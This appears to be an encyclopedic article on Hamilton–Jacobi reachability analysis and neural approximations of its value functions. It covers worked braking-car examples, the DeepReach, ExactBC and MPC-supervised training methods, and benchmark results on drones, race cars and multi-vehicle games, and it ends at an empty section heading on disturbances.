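# Neural approximation of reachability value functions and the correction of their errors

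## Reachability value functions and why they are learned

Hamilton–Jacobi reachability analysis is a method in control theory for finding the states from which a controller can still keep a system from failing. The system may be a car, an aircraft, a walking robot or several vehicles together, and the designer decides what counts as failure, such as a collision or a fall. The method computes a value function, which assigns a number to every state. The number is positive if some way of steering avoids failure for as long as the analysis looks ahead, even in the worst case for the wind, other vehicles and anything else outside the controller's command. It is zero or negative if no way of steering can guarantee this. Engineers have computed value functions on grids since the early 2000s, but the computation required grows exponentially with the number of state variables and becomes impractical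 beyond about five. Since 2020 many researchers have therefore trained neural networks to approximate the function, and much of their work has dealt with the errors those networks make.

Distance to the nearest obstacle is a poor substitute for the value function. Hsu, Hu and Fisac (2023), in *The Safety Filter*, a review of safe control methods, give the example of a drone that has not hit anything but is flying towards an obstacle too fast to avoid it. Derajić (2026), in *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation*, notes that safety also depends on the robot's orientation, the limits of its actuators, the range of its sensors and the motion of the obstacles.

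### The value function of a braking car

A car heading straight for a wall is about the smallest example in which distance alone misleads. Let p be its distance from the wall, v the speed at which it closes that distance, and a the hardest braking available. The pair x = (p, v) is the state. The control u is the braking that the driver applies, anywhere from 0 to a. The dynamics, meaning the rule by which the state changes, are

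ṗ = −v, v̇ = −u

until the car comes to rest. This is a version of the double integrator, a standard benchmark because its safe states have an exact formula; *Safe Autonomous Racing via Approximate Reachability on Ego-vision* (2021), for instance, uses it to check learned safety values against the truth.

The dynamics of a general system are ẋ = f(x, u, d). The extra input d is the disturbance, which stays within known bounds and represents anything that affects the motion but that the controller does not choose, such as wind or errors in the model. In *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability*, a tutorial by Bansal, Chen and colleagues (2017), it also represents the pilot of a second aircraft.

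The states to avoid make up the failure set, which for the car is p ≤ 0. A target function l(x) is at most zero exactly when x is in this set. The usual choice is the signed distance to the set, positive outside and negative inside, so for the car l(x) = p.

The value V(x, τ) is the smallest l that occurs along the trajectory from x during the next τ seconds, when the controller plays as well as possible and the disturbance as badly as possible:

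V(x, τ) = inf over d, sup over u, of the minimum of l(x(s)) for 0 ≤ s ≤ τ.

Here τ is the time to go, the time left before the horizon T of the analysis ends (τ = T − t). Without a disturbance, the best the driver can do is brake fully, which stops the car after v/a seconds and v²/(2a) metres. For an approaching car and a horizon at least that long,

V = p − v²/(2a).

If a = 5 m/s² and v = 10 m/s, the braking distance is 10 m. At 12 m from the wall, V = 2 and the car stops two metres short. At 10 m, V = 0 and the unsafe region begins. At 9 m, V = −1 and the car stops one metre behind the wall, since the model lets it pass through. A car that stands still or backs away has V = p, because it will never be nearer to the wall than it is now.

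A short horizon gives a higher value. If τ is less than v/a, the car is still moving when the analysis ends, and V = p − vτ + aτ²/2. From 9 m at 10 m/s, V is 1.5 for a horizon of one second and −1 for two seconds. The crash happens after about 1.37 s, so the one-second analysis misses it.

The states with V ≤ 0 form the backward reachable tube, and all other states form the safe set. The tube never shrinks as τ increases, and for the car at a given speed it stops growing once τ reaches v/a. Bansal and colleagues distinguish the tube from the backward reachable set, which holds only the states from which the system is in failure at exactly the end of the horizon. An aircraft that flew through another's protected zone and left it before the end of the horizon would not count as a failure under this second definition.

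If the road has an unknown slope, then v̇ = −u + d, with d between −1 and 1 m/s². In the worst case only 4 m/s² of braking is left, so at 10 m/s the unsafe region begins at 12.5 m. In general, it also matters whether the control or the disturbance chooses first. Mitchell, Bayen and Tomlin (2005) let the disturbance respond to the control's present choice but not to its future ones in *A Time-Dependent Hamilton–Jacobi Formulation of Reachable Sets for Continuous Dynamic Games*, the standard reference for the method. They deliberately gave the disturbance this slight advantage because it can make the tube too large, but never too small, for a controller that acts on the current state.

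### The equation behind it

Nobody can try every control signal from every state, so the computation works backwards from short horizons to long ones. Suppose V is known for time to go τ. For a slightly longer horizon, let the system move for a moment under the best control and the worst disturbance, read off V at the new state, and keep the smaller of that number and the present l. In the limit of short steps this recipe becomes the Hamilton–Jacobi inequality,

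max{∂V/∂τ − H, V − l} = 0, with V = l at τ = 0,

where H is the Hamiltonian,

H = max over u, min over d, of ∇V · f(x, u, d).

The gradient ∇V consists of the slopes of V along each state variable, so ∇V · f is the rate at which V changes as the system moves. H is then the best rate the controller can guarantee against the worst disturbance. The inequality requires both terms inside the braces to be at most zero and at least one to equal zero. V − l is zero where the worst moment is the present, as for the car backing away. Everywhere else the other term is zero, so V changes with the horizon at the rate H.

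For the approaching car and a long horizon, ∇V = (1, −v/a), which at 10 m/s is (1, −2). An extra metre of road adds one metre of margin, and an extra metre per second of speed removes two metres. The rate of change of V is −v + (v/a)u = −10 + 2u. The margin shrinks by 10 metres per second with no braking and by 4 metres per second at u = 3, and it stays constant at u = 5. So H = 0 under full braking, which is consistent with V no longer depending on τ.

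The same algebra gives the braking command. The coefficient of u is v/a, which is positive whenever the car is approaching, so the maximum is at u = a. For any system, the optimal safe control is the u that attains the maximum in H. *DeepReach* (Bansal and Tomlin, 2020), which introduced the best-known neural method, notes that for most mechanical systems the inputs enter the dynamics linearly and H has a closed formula. Because the optimal control depends on the slopes of V, a learned V needs accurate slopes as well as accurate values. If an approximation got the sign of ∂V/∂v wrong, the formula would release the brake.

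The car's value function has a continuous gradient, but most value functions do not. If there is a second wall behind the car, L metres from the first, l becomes the smaller of p and L − p. It then has a kink (an abrupt change of slope) halfway between the walls, and V has a kink too. Mitchell and colleagues point out that kinks can develop even when l and the dynamics are smooth. The gradient does not exist at a kink, so the inequality cannot hold there in the ordinary sense, and requiring it only at the other points does not determine V. For example, suppose |dV/dx| = 1 on an interval, with V = 0 at both ends. A function with a single peak satisfies this equation except at the peak, but every zigzag with slopes of 1 and −1 that is zero at both ends also satisfies it except at its kinks. The definition of a viscosity solution selects one function. At each kink, it considers smooth functions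 that touch the graph from above or below and requires their slopes to satisfy a one-sided version of the inequality. Under standard regularity conditions, the value function is the only function that meets this definition. *Contract2Reach* (2026) traces this uniqueness to a comparison principle. The name comes from a related construction that adds a small smoothing term, like the viscosity of a fluid, and lets it shrink to zero. *HJ-Gauss* (2026) bounds the gap between the smoothed and exact solutions by a constant times the square root of the smoothing coefficient.

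Even the rule that V ≤ 0 means unsafe needs a condition that the 2005 theorem left out, as Hirsch, McEneaney and colleagues (2026) showed in *An Update to the Level Set Theorems in Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*. The failure set must be closed, and for each state and control, the velocities that the disturbance can produce must form a convex set. In their counterexample, the obstacle is a single point, and the disturbance can push fully left or fully right but nothing in between. The equation gives V = 0 at some starting states from which the controller can always avoid the point. For avoidance problems like this one, the discrepancy occurs at V = 0 and makes the rule treat safe states as unsafe, and Hirsch and colleagues do not think practitioners need to worry about it.

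When the set is a goal instead of a failure, control and disturbance swap roles, and the tube contains the states from which the controller can guarantee reaching the goal. In reach-avoid problems, the controller must reach a goal while avoiding failure on the way. *Hamilton-Jacobi Formulation for Reach-Avoid Differential Games* (Margellos and Lygeros, 2009) put these problems in this framework, and *Reach-Avoid Problems with Time-Varying Dynamics, Targets and Constraints* (Fisac, Chen and colleagues, 2014) extended it to moving goals and obstacles.

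### The safety filter

On a working robot, V mostly serves as a safety filter, which lets a nominal controller act until V indicates that the system is about to become unsafe, and then overrides it. Hsu and colleagues call the ideal filter least-restrictive because it blocks only those actions that would immediately take the system out of the largest safe set. For the car, a cruise control may hold 10 m/s until the wall is a little more than 10 m away, and then full braking takes over. The extra distance depends on the control loop. A loop that runs 20 times a second lets the car cover half a metre between decisions, so the override has to come by about V = 0.5. Applying the optimal safe control constantly would also be safe, but *Robust Control Barrier-Value Functions for Safety-Critical Control* (2021) rejects this as too restrictive, since the system would never move any closer to the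 boundary. The car would brake to a halt wherever it was. Separating the task from safety seems to sacrifice little performance when V is exact. In a double-integrator test with exactly computed values, *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that combining separately computed task and safety functions at run time was already near-optimal.

### What a grid costs

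The classical solver stores V at the points of a regular grid over the state space. It starts from V = l, estimates the gradient at each point from the neighbouring points, evaluates H, and moves V a small step forward in τ. For a tube it then keeps the smaller of the old and the new value. This works for almost any nonlinear dynamics and any shape of failure set. The difficulty is the number of points. With 101 per axis:

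| State variables | Grid values | Memory at 4 bytes each |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 10⁴ | 41 kB |
| 3 | about 10⁶ | 4 MB |
| 4 | about 10⁸ | 416 MB |
| 6 | about 10¹² | 4.2 TB |
| 9 | about 10¹⁸ | 4.4 million TB |

Nine is not an exotic number. Three vehicles, each with two coordinates and a heading, already have nine state variables.

Better hardware has done little to raise the number of variables that grid solvers can handle. In 2005 Mitchell and colleagues described problems with four or five variables as "slow but feasible". Fifteen years later Bansal and Tomlin still put the limit at about five, and noted that attempts at seven used very coarse grids, on which numerical errors built up quickly. The current state of the art is probably the GPU solver that Weekly and Bayen (2026) describe in *Online Hamilton–Jacobi Reachability Onboard the Robot Control Loop*. It solves a three-variable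 pursuit problem with 51 points per axis in 9 milliseconds, fast enough to recompute the whole tube inside a robot's control loop. With 101 points per axis the same problem takes 102 milliseconds. A four-variable problem takes 16 milliseconds with 31 points per axis but 220 milliseconds with 51, about seven times too long for a loop running at 30 Hz. Weekly and Bayen write that "we only move the constants", and above four variables they recommend splitting the system into smaller parts or learning the value function. Splitting only works for systems whose structure allows it, so learning is the more general option.

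### The first networks, and what they give up

A neural network takes a state and a time and returns a value, so there is no grid to store. According to Bansal and Tomlin, the memory it needs depends on how complicated the value function is, not directly on the number of state variables.

The idea predates DeepReach. At a control conference in December 2006, Djeridane and Lygeros presented *Neural approximation of PDE solutions*, which used a feed-forward network as a trial solution of the Hamilton–Jacobi equation and drew training points at random from the state space. At the same conference, Niarchos and Lygeros presented *A Neural Approximation to Continuous Time Reachability Computations*. They drew random initial states, tried random controls that switch between extreme settings, and trained the network on the best cost found for each state. Both papers treated the problem of keeping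 an aircraft inside its flight envelope, with two or three state variables, few enough for a grid to handle easily. Modern methods still use both sources of training signal, the equation and simulated trajectories.

Grid methods require a lot of computation, but they are supported by convergence theory. Tabbara, Badr and Sibai (2025), in *A Quantitative Approach to Reach-Avoid Reachability Analysis for Discrete-Time Nonlinear Control Systems*, cite two classical results. Crandall and Lions proved that monotone finite-difference schemes, in which raising the value at one point never lowers the result at another, converge to the viscosity solution with an error on the order of the square root of the time step. Barles and Souganidis proved convergence for a wider class of monotone schemes, but without a rate. Practical solvers use fifth-order formulas for the gradient, which are not monotone,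 so the evidence for their accuracy is partly empirical. Mitchell and colleagues compared their solver with about 240,000 exactly known boundary points of a two-vehicle collision problem. The largest error was about one grid cell and the average was below 3% of a cell, and both shrank as the grid became finer.

A grid solution is still not guaranteed to be conservative. At any finite spacing, its error can have either sign, so it can label an unsafe state safe. For discrete-time systems, Tabbara and colleagues give upper and lower bounds on V that hold at every resolution, and they tested their method on systems with up to five state variables. Without such bounds, a user can still halve the grid spacing and see how far the boundary moves.

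Neural methods have no setting that reduces the error as dependably. Adding neurons or training points, or training for longer, may reduce it, but nothing in the training itself shows by how much. There are partial exceptions, such as the convergence result that Djeridane, Cruck and Lygeros (2007) proved in *A learning theory approach to the computation of reachable sets* for a randomised neural scheme with a finite number of training points. In general, though, a trained network comes with no bound on its distance from the true V. For the car, an error of two metres is enough to cause a crash. At 9 m and 10 m/s the true value is −1. If the network returns +1, the filter leaves the cruise control in charge even though no braking can stop the car in time. The later literature calls this a false-safe state.

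## Training a network on the Hamilton-Jacobi equation

DeepReach, the method of Bansal and Tomlin, trains a value network without labelled data. Training it like an image classifier would require many states labelled with their correct values, and nobody has such labels for a system with nine state variables, because computing them is the original problem. DeepReach instead computes how much the network's output violates the Hamilton–Jacobi inequality, which it can do at any state and time to go, and adjusts the network to reduce that amount.

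### One step of training

The network, with weights θ, takes a state x and a time to go τ and returns a value V_θ(x, τ). The 2020 version has three hidden layers of 512 neurons each. Each training step starts from about 65,000 states drawn uniformly at random from the region of interest, each paired with a time to go. Bansal and Tomlin rescale each state variable to the range −1 to 1 and time to the range 0 to 1, which they found improves convergence.

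The inequality contains the slopes of V along time and each state variable. Because a network is an explicit formula, software can compute its slopes at a single point by applying the chain rule, a technique called automatic differentiation. The slopes determine the Hamiltonian H, and the error at the sampled point is the absolute value of max{∂V_θ/∂τ − H, V_θ − l}.

The braking car is again 12 m from the wall at 10 m/s, with at most 5 m/s² of braking and one second to go. The true value is 4.5, and its slope is 1 along distance, −1 along speed and −5 along τ. Full braking gives H = −10 + 5 = −5, so ∂V/∂τ − H = 0. V − l is 4.5 − 12 = −7.5, so the larger of the two numbers is zero, as the inequality requires. If a half-trained network has a slope of −0.6 along speed and everything else right, then H = −10 + 3 = −7 and the error is −5 + 7 = 2. Training changes the weights to reduce this error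 without using the correct value of 4.5.

A network that returned 6.5 at this point, with all the slopes right, would also have an error of zero. Adding a constant to V leaves its slopes unchanged, and V is still below l. Even a constant function satisfies the inequality if it lies below l everywhere, since all its slopes are zero. Only the terminal condition, V = l at τ = 0, rules such functions out. The loss, the number that training minimises, therefore has two parts:

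loss = |V_θ(x, 0) − l(x)| + λ · |max{∂V_θ/∂τ − H, V_θ − l}|,

averaged over the samples. The weight λ sets the importance of the equation relative to the terminal condition. Bansal and Tomlin chose it so that both parts were about equal at the start.

Correct values are known only at τ = 0, and training has to extend them from there to longer horizons, so the order of training matters. For the first 10,000 steps, λ is zero and the network learns only to reproduce l. Over the next 100,000 steps, the range of sampled times grows linearly from zero to the full horizon, a schedule called the time curriculum. Short horizons stay in the sample throughout, so training keeps correcting the values there.

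In *Bridging Model Predictive Control and Deep Learning for Scalable Reachability Analysis*, Feng, Qiu and Bansal (2025) tested the effect of the curriculum in a variant of DeepReach that adds values from simulated trajectories to the loss. They measured the recovered volume, which is the share of the state space that still counts as safe after a sampling test raises the threshold from zero to a correction level δ. Without the curriculum, the recovered volume fell from 93.7% to zero for a quadrotor with 13 state variables and from 76.1% to zero for a race car with seven. It hardly changed for a simple drone problem (24.6% against 23.5%).

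Each sample also needs its own value of H, so 100,000 steps require about 6.5 billion evaluations. These take little compute when H has a closed formula. For more complicated dynamics, finding the best control and the worst disturbance may require a numerical optimisation at every sample, and *Implicit DeepReach Without Implicit Differentiation* (2026) describes the resulting computational load as an open problem.

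### Why the network uses sines

Each neuron computes a weighted sum of its inputs and applies a fixed nonlinear function, called the activation function, to the result. The most common choice is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. A ReLU network is piecewise linear, so its slopes are constant on each piece and jump at the edges. If the horizon is long enough for the braking car to stop, the true slope of V with respect to speed v is −v/a. This slope changes smoothly with v, but a ReLU network can only approximate it with a step function. Errors in the slopes distort both the training loss and the safety controller's commands.

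DeepReach uses the sine function instead, following *Implicit Neural Representations with Periodic Activation Functions* (Sitzmann, Martel and colleagues, 2020). The derivative of a sine is a cosine, which is a shifted sine, so every derivative of a sine network is also a sine network. Smooth alternatives such as tanh also have derivatives of every order, but Sitzmann and colleagues found that these derivatives were often badly behaved and missed fine detail. In one experiment, they trained a sine network only on the gradients of an image, and it reproduced the image apart from some variation in brightness. The terminal condition removes the same ambiguity in DeepReach.

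Sine networks need carefully chosen starting weights. Sitzmann and colleagues saw slow training and poor accuracy with other choices. Their scheme keeps the spread of the neurons' outputs the same from layer to layer. It also multiplies the first layer's weights by 30, so the sines pass through several periods as an input goes from −1 to 1.

### Air3D and the larger games

Bansal and Tomlin tested all this first on Air3D, the two-vehicle collision problem that Mitchell and colleagues had used for their grid solver. An evader and a pursuer move at the same constant speed v and can only steer. The evader's turn rate ω_e is the control and the pursuer's turn rate ω_p is the disturbance. Seen from the evader, the pursuer is at position (x₁, x₂) with relative heading x₃, and

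ẋ₁ = −v + v cos x₃ + ω_e x₂, ẋ₂ = v sin x₃ − ω_e x₁, ẋ₃ = ω_p − ω_e.

The speed is 0.75 m/s, both turn rates are limited to 3 rad/s, and the horizon is one second. A collision means a distance of 0.25 m or less, so l = √(x₁² + x₂²) − 0.25. Writing q₁, q₂ and q₃ for the slopes of V, the definition of H gives

H = q₁(−v + v cos x₃) + q₂ v sin x₃ + 3|q₁x₂ − q₂x₁ − q₃| − 3|q₃|.

The absolute values appear because each vehicle does best by turning as hard as it can in one direction or the other.

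Air3D is a popular test because it has a nearly exact solution, even though its tube is not convex and has kinks. DeepReach's mean squared error was 1.9 × 10⁻⁴ against that solution and 1.0 × 10⁻⁴ against a grid with 101 points per axis. The tube volume error, the share of the volume on the wrong side of the boundary, was 0.43%. Training took 16 hours on one GPU. But local errors can be larger than the average. *Convergence Guarantees for Neural Network-Based Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (2024) trained the published Air3D network a little further on the largest error instead of the average, which noticeably reduced its worst deviation from the true values.

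Bansal and Tomlin compared sine, ReLU, tanh and sigmoid activations by training Air3D networks with each, using five random seeds per activation. The mean squared error was about ten times higher with each of the other three than with sine. Sine is not essential, though. In *Forward Trajectory Steering for Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, Park and Tu (2026) trained on the equation with swish, a smooth relative of ReLU, and without a time curriculum. On a three-variable pursuit game, the set their network labelled safe and the set its controller kept safe overlapped by 97%. Training took about a minute on one Nvidia H200 GPU, so the 16-hour figure is out of date.

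Bansal and Tomlin next tested the same game with six state variables, two position coordinates and a heading for each vehicle. The value still depends only on the relative position and heading, so they could convert the learned function back to three variables and check it. The mean squared error was 2.1 × 10⁻⁴ and training took 17 hours, almost the same as before. That fits their view that the complexity of the value function determines how much computation is needed. The test was favourable, though, because the six-variable function is the three-variable one in other coordinates.

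The problem with two evaders and one pursuer has nine variables and no such shortcut. The function l is the smallest of the three pairwise distances, minus 0.25 m. Engineers usually compute the unsafe states for each pair of vehicles and take the union. This misses states in which an evader can escape the pursuer only by running into the other evader. The tube that DeepReach learned in 20 hours contained an extra region of such states. In simulation, the two evaders collided with each other when the pursuer started inside this region and narrowly escaped when it started just outside. Two trajectories are weak evidence, and the collision does not prove that a better controller would also have failed.

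Wang and Wu (2023), in *Enhancing the Performance of DeepReach on High-Dimensional Systems through Optimizing Activation Functions*, measured an error rate for the nine-variable game by simulating 100,000 random starting states under the learned control and disturbance. They counted a violation when a state the network labelled safe led to a collision, or when one it labelled unsafe did not. The standard sine network had a violation rate of 19.0%, far above the 0.43% for Air3D. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because an "unsafe" state may avoid a collision in simulation only because the learned pursuer plays badly. Still, the violation rate shows that accuracy on Air3D is a poor guide to accuracy in nine dimensions.

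Wang and Wu mainly tested whether a mix of sine and ReLU layers would work better, as ReLU networks are easier to optimise. The all-ReLU network gave 23.5%. Every network with sine in both the first and the last hidden layer stayed below 20%, while sine in the first and ReLU in the last gave about 27%, worse than the all-ReLU network. One mixed network beat the standard one by 0.03 percentage points, well within the sampling error. The best result, 18.4%, came from adding another sine layer. They report a single network per arrangement and warn that the pattern may not carry over to other systems. The all-ReLU network trained in 98 minutes and the all-sine network in 125.

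The last of the original examples is a reach-avoid problem with ten variables. A car has to pass a stranded vehicle by moving into the lane of an oncoming car. Each moving car has a position, heading, speed and steering angle, and the controls are the acceleration and steering rate of both. Both cars must reach their goals without hitting anything or leaving the road. The terminal condition sets V at τ = 0 to the largest of three values: the two cars' distances to their goals, and a function that is positive wherever they collide or leave the road. After 25 hours of training, the controller made the oncoming car swerve towards the kerb and the other car pass closer to the stranded vehicle. The same network handled a second scenario without retraining, in which the oncoming car started nearer the centre line and had to swerve harder. Bansal and Tomlin give no error rate for this problem.

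### Building the terminal condition into the network

The weight λ was a weak point of the original loss. With too little weight on the terminal condition, the network can satisfy the equation while starting from wrong values, which then spread to every longer horizon. With too much, it reproduces l well and the equation badly. Singh, Feng and Bansal (2024), in *Exact Imposition of Safety Boundary Conditions in Neural Reachable Tubes*, removed the choice by writing the value function as

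V_θ(x, τ) = l(x) + τ · N_θ(x, τ),

where N_θ is the output of the network. At τ = 0 the second term vanishes, so V_θ equals l whatever the weights are. The loss then consists of the equation error alone and λ disappears. They call the method ExactBC, for exact boundary conditions. For the approaching car, N_θ has to learn −v + aτ/2 as long as the car is still moving, which is minus its average speed over the horizon.

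The new form needs a different pretraining step. At τ = 0, the time derivative of V_θ is N_θ(x, 0), so random starting weights give V_θ a random initial rate of change. Singh and colleagues therefore first train N_θ(x, 0) towards zero, then run the usual curriculum.

They compared ExactBC with DeepReach on four systems, using five seeds each and an automatic scheme to rebalance DeepReach's loss. They also tested an intermediate version, V_θ = l + N_θ, in which the network learns the difference from l but that difference is not forced to be zero at τ = 0. The table gives the average recovered volume at a safety level of 99.99%.

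| System | State variables | DeepReach | l + N_θ | ExactBC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rimless wheel (a simple model of walking) | 2 | 44.1% | 41.1% | 51.4% |
| Bicycle robot among five obstacles | 5 | 41.4% | 35.4% | 61.1% |
| Rocket landing | 6 | 0.4% | 11.7% | 33.4% |
| Three aircraft | 9 | 62.3% | 55.1% | 68.6% |

The halfway version did worse than DeepReach on three of the four systems, so the gain comes from the factor τ rather than from learning a difference. The new pretraining step had little effect on the averages, but for the three aircraft it cut the standard deviation across seeds from 6.3 to 2.1 percentage points.

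For the bicycle robot, ExactBC found only slightly more of the true volume than DeepReach before correction (95% versus 92%). But the correction had to remove much more of DeepReach's safe set because DeepReach's largest errors were bigger. Singh and colleagues suspect that the narrow gaps between the obstacles are responsible.

ExactBC has since become the standard form of the method, and *ConDR* (2026) calls it DeepReach. Park and Tu use V_θ = l − τ · N_θ², which also guarantees V_θ ≤ l at every horizon. Under plain equation training, this change reduced the relative error from 0.65 to 0.36 on a drone problem but raised it from 0.09 to 0.13 on the pursuit game.

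### Where training fails

Removing λ did not make training reliable, and the failures have little to do with the size of the system. One of the worst cases is a drone that moves only up and down and has to avoid the floor and the ceiling. It has three variables: height, vertical speed and a constant K for the strength of its motor. Feng and colleagues trained DeepReach with ExactBC on it and got a function that was far too optimistic, with a mean squared error of 7.81 and a recovered volume of zero, although the true safe set fills 26% of the state space. Guiding the training with a few hundred simulated starting states reduced the error to 0.009, so the original failure came from the training rather than from the network or the equation.

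*Contract2Reach* reports the same failure on the drone at every learning rate tested. (The learning rate is the size of the steps by which training changes the weights.) Even at the best rate, 81% of the states that plain DeepReach labelled safe failed. In a 40-variable problem, however, the outcome depended on the learning rate. The overlap between the predicted and actual sets, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.93 at the best rate but averaged 0.52 across rates, with a standard deviation of 0.48, so some rates must have given almost no overlap. On the 13-variable quadrotor, the learning rate hardly mattered. A user has no obvious way to tell beforehand which of these cases a new system will resemble.

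Feng and colleagues blame training failures on the weak signal from the equation error. In their race car example, the learned function stayed at l throughout the curriculum, and the recovered volume was zero. If V_θ = l at all horizons, the error is max{−H, 0}, which is zero wherever the car is not getting closer to the edge of the track. The error therefore provides no signal for correcting the function in large parts of the state space, even though the function ignores the future completely.

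High dimensions weaken the signal further, because uniform samples rarely land where they are needed. The 40-variable problem has one "publisher" variable that decays on its own and 39 "subscriber" variables that it influences. The goal is to reach the target set, where the publisher's square plus the mean square of the subscribers is below 0.0625. If every variable is sampled uniformly between −1 and 1, fewer than one sample in a trillion lies in this set, and a full training run draws fewer than ten billion. Park and Tu's plain equation training, with uniform samples and no curriculum, had an overlap of zero in all three runs. Changing only where the samples came from raised the overlap to 0.99. *Boundary Sampling to Learn Predictive Safety Filters via Pontryagin's Maximum Principle* (2026) likewise identifies inefficient use of data as DeepReach's main limitation on complex high-dimensional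 systems.

Long horizons are difficult because errors add up. If the slope of V_θ along τ is wrong by 0.1 m per second throughout, the value is off by 0.1 m after one second and by 1 m after ten. Air3D and the four problems of Feng and colleagues have horizons of only 1 to 1.2 seconds. *Neural Backward Reach-Avoid Tubes with MPC Supervision for High-Dimensional Systems* (2026) found that standard DeepReach training failed on spacecraft docking, partly because errors at short horizons compounded at longer horizons. The reach-avoid form of the equation also left the training gradients close to zero over most of the state space.

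Bansal and Tomlin regard the curse of dimensionality as a fundamental limit of every method based on dynamic programming, and they did not expect DeepReach to overcome it in general. They took their results with nine and ten variables as a sign that the value functions of many common robots have a simpler, low-dimensional structure. Later results fit this view. In the tests of Feng and colleagues, the seven-variable race car needed five hours of training and about 300,000 simulated starting states, while the 13-variable quadrotor needed three hours and 30,000 states. The 40-variable system took 2.8 hours, but it is much simpler than its size suggests. Once the publisher's path is known, each subscriber moves independently of the others, so *Contract2Reach* can compute the exact value from one-variable formulas.

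## Adding simulated trajectories to the training signal

Away from τ = 0, the equation error contains no estimate of the value itself, but a simulated trajectory, or rollout, provides one. Suppose the car is 12 m from the wall and moving at 10 m/s, and a simulated driver brakes at 4.5 m/s². The car stops after 11.1 m, so the smallest l along the way is 0.9. The true value is 2, which only full braking achieves.

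Without a disturbance, V(x, τ) is the best result of any control signal, so every particular signal gives a lower bound:

(smallest l(x(s)) for 0 ≤ s ≤ τ under that signal) ≤ V(x, τ).

A positive result proves that the state is safe for that horizon, but a negative one doesn't prove it unsafe. Braking at only 4 m/s² from the same state gives −0.5, even though full braking stops the car in time. A better policy tightens the bound, but even the best of a hundred attempts gives only a lower bound. Simulating in discrete time weakens this guarantee slightly. With Euler's method, the simplest integration rule, and steps of 0.02 s, the fully braking car stops after 10.1 m instead of 10 m, so the label is 0.1 too low. For a car speeding up towards the wall, the same method would make the label too high.

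### Labels from a sampling planner

Feng and colleagues add such labels to DeepReach, in a method that later papers call DeepReach-MPC. MPC stands for model predictive control, a family of methods that use a model of the system to plan controls over a limited horizon. Starting from a random state and time to go, their planner simulates a nominal control sequence and 99 random variations of it. The sequence with the highest minimum of l becomes the nominal sequence for the next round. Because each round includes the current nominal sequence, this minimum never decreases from one round to the next. The minimum after ten rounds becomes the label.

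Each rollout yields more than one label, because states along the best trajectory can be labelled too. The label for such a state, with the time remaining at that point, is the smallest l over the rest of the trajectory. Feng and colleagues collect these labels only up to the moment when l is smallest, because later controls do not affect the result and so the search has not improved them. For the vertical drone of the previous section, 300 starting states gave about 10,000 labels in roughly a second.

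Long horizons are hard for this planner because its 1,000 random attempts cover the space of possible controls poorly. For a quadrotor with four inputs, one second of control in steps of 0.02 s already takes 200 numbers. Feng and colleagues therefore refine the labels as training proceeds. Whenever the time curriculum advances by 0.2 s, the planner simulates only the first 0.2 s and takes the learned value at the state it reaches. The new label is the smaller of that value and the smallest l on the simulated stretch. Without this refinement, the mean squared error on the drone rose from 0.009 to 0.229, and the recovered volume fell from 24.6% to 20.0%.

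A refined label is no longer a lower bound on the true value. After 0.2 s of full braking, the car is 10.1 m from the wall at 9 m/s, and the true value is still 2. If the network returns 3 for that state, the label for the starting state is also 3, so an error at a short horizon becomes a training target at a longer one.

Training has three phases. At first the network fits only the labels. During the curriculum, the loss is

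equation error + λ · |V_θ − label|,

where λ follows the ratio of the two terms' gradients, so that both have about the same influence on the weights. The last phase uses a smaller learning rate and a heavier penalty for false-safe states. Where V_θ is positive and the label negative, the label error counts 100 · V_θ times. A value of 0.5 with a label of −0.1 then costs 30 instead of 0.6.

The curriculum loss penalises values above and below the label equally, although if the label is a true lower bound, only values below it are certainly wrong. The last phase even penalises values that may be right, since better controls might have kept the state safe. There is a practical case for this caution, because by this stage the planner starts from the learned policy. A negative label therefore means that that policy and many variations of it failed from that state.

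### The benchmarks and the results

Two of Feng and colleagues' test systems have become common benchmarks. The first is a quadrotor with 13 state variables: three coordinates (up to 3 m from the origin), four numbers for its orientation (a quaternion), three velocities (up to 5 m/s) and three turn rates (up to 5 rad/s). The inputs are the total thrust and three angular accelerations. The quadrotor is a disc of radius 0.17 m and must avoid an infinitely tall cylinder of radius 0.5 m for one second. The failure set fills only 3.1% of the state space, so even a crude approximation can appear accurate.

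The second is the publisher–subscriber system, which comes from Sharpless, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Linear Supervision for Nonlinear, High-Dimensional Neural Control and Differential Games*. With the publisher as x₀ and the subscribers as xᵢ, the dynamics are

ẋ₀ = a x₀ + α sin(x₀) x₀²

ẋᵢ = −x₀ + a xᵢ + b uᵢ + c dᵢ − β x₀ xᵢ².

The inputs uᵢ and dᵢ lie between −1 and 1, and the other letters are constants. The target is again reached when x₀² plus the mean of the xᵢ² is at most r². Because this condition is a sum over subscribers, the value at a fixed final time is the sum of the values of many two-variable games, which can be solved on a grid. For a tube, the sum can be too low because the subscribers may reach their lowest costs at different times, but it is exact when all subscribers are equal.

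Feng and colleagues used 39 subscribers, no disturbance, α = 20 and β = 0. They state the target condition for each subscriber separately, with r² = 0.5. With β = 0, the only nonlinear term acts on the publisher, which no input affects.

The table gives the recovered volume and the training time. The volume is a percentage of the true tube for the publisher–subscriber system and of the whole state space for the others.

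| System | State variables | Equation only | Labels only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vertical drone | 3 | 0% (0.05 h) | 0% (0.1 h) | 24.6% (0.1 h) |
| Race car | 7 | 0% (2.0 h) | 0% (4.5 h) | 76.1% (5.0 h) |
| Quadrotor | 13 | 71.3% (1.6 h) | 43.0% (2.5 h) | 93.7% (3.0 h) |
| Publisher–subscriber | 40 | 38.2% (1.3 h) | – | 97.1% (2.8 h) |

On the quadrotor, training on 15 million labels alone did worse than training on the equation alone. Feng and colleagues attribute this to gaps between the labels, which are still sparse in 13 dimensions. The combined method needed only about 230,000 labels, presumably because the equation constrains the function between them. On the drone, the network trained on labels alone had a mean squared error of 0.41, far lower than plain DeepReach's, but its values were so noisy that no verified safe set remained.

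The fourth method in the comparison was a neural control barrier function, a learned function whose gradient is meant to keep the system inside a safe set indefinitely. After six hours of training, it labelled 51.7% of the quadrotor's states safe. On the race track, its safe set overlapped heavily with the area outside the track. The sampling test that produced the other figures does not apply to this method, so its true safe volume may be smaller.

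### When a disturbance plays against the controller

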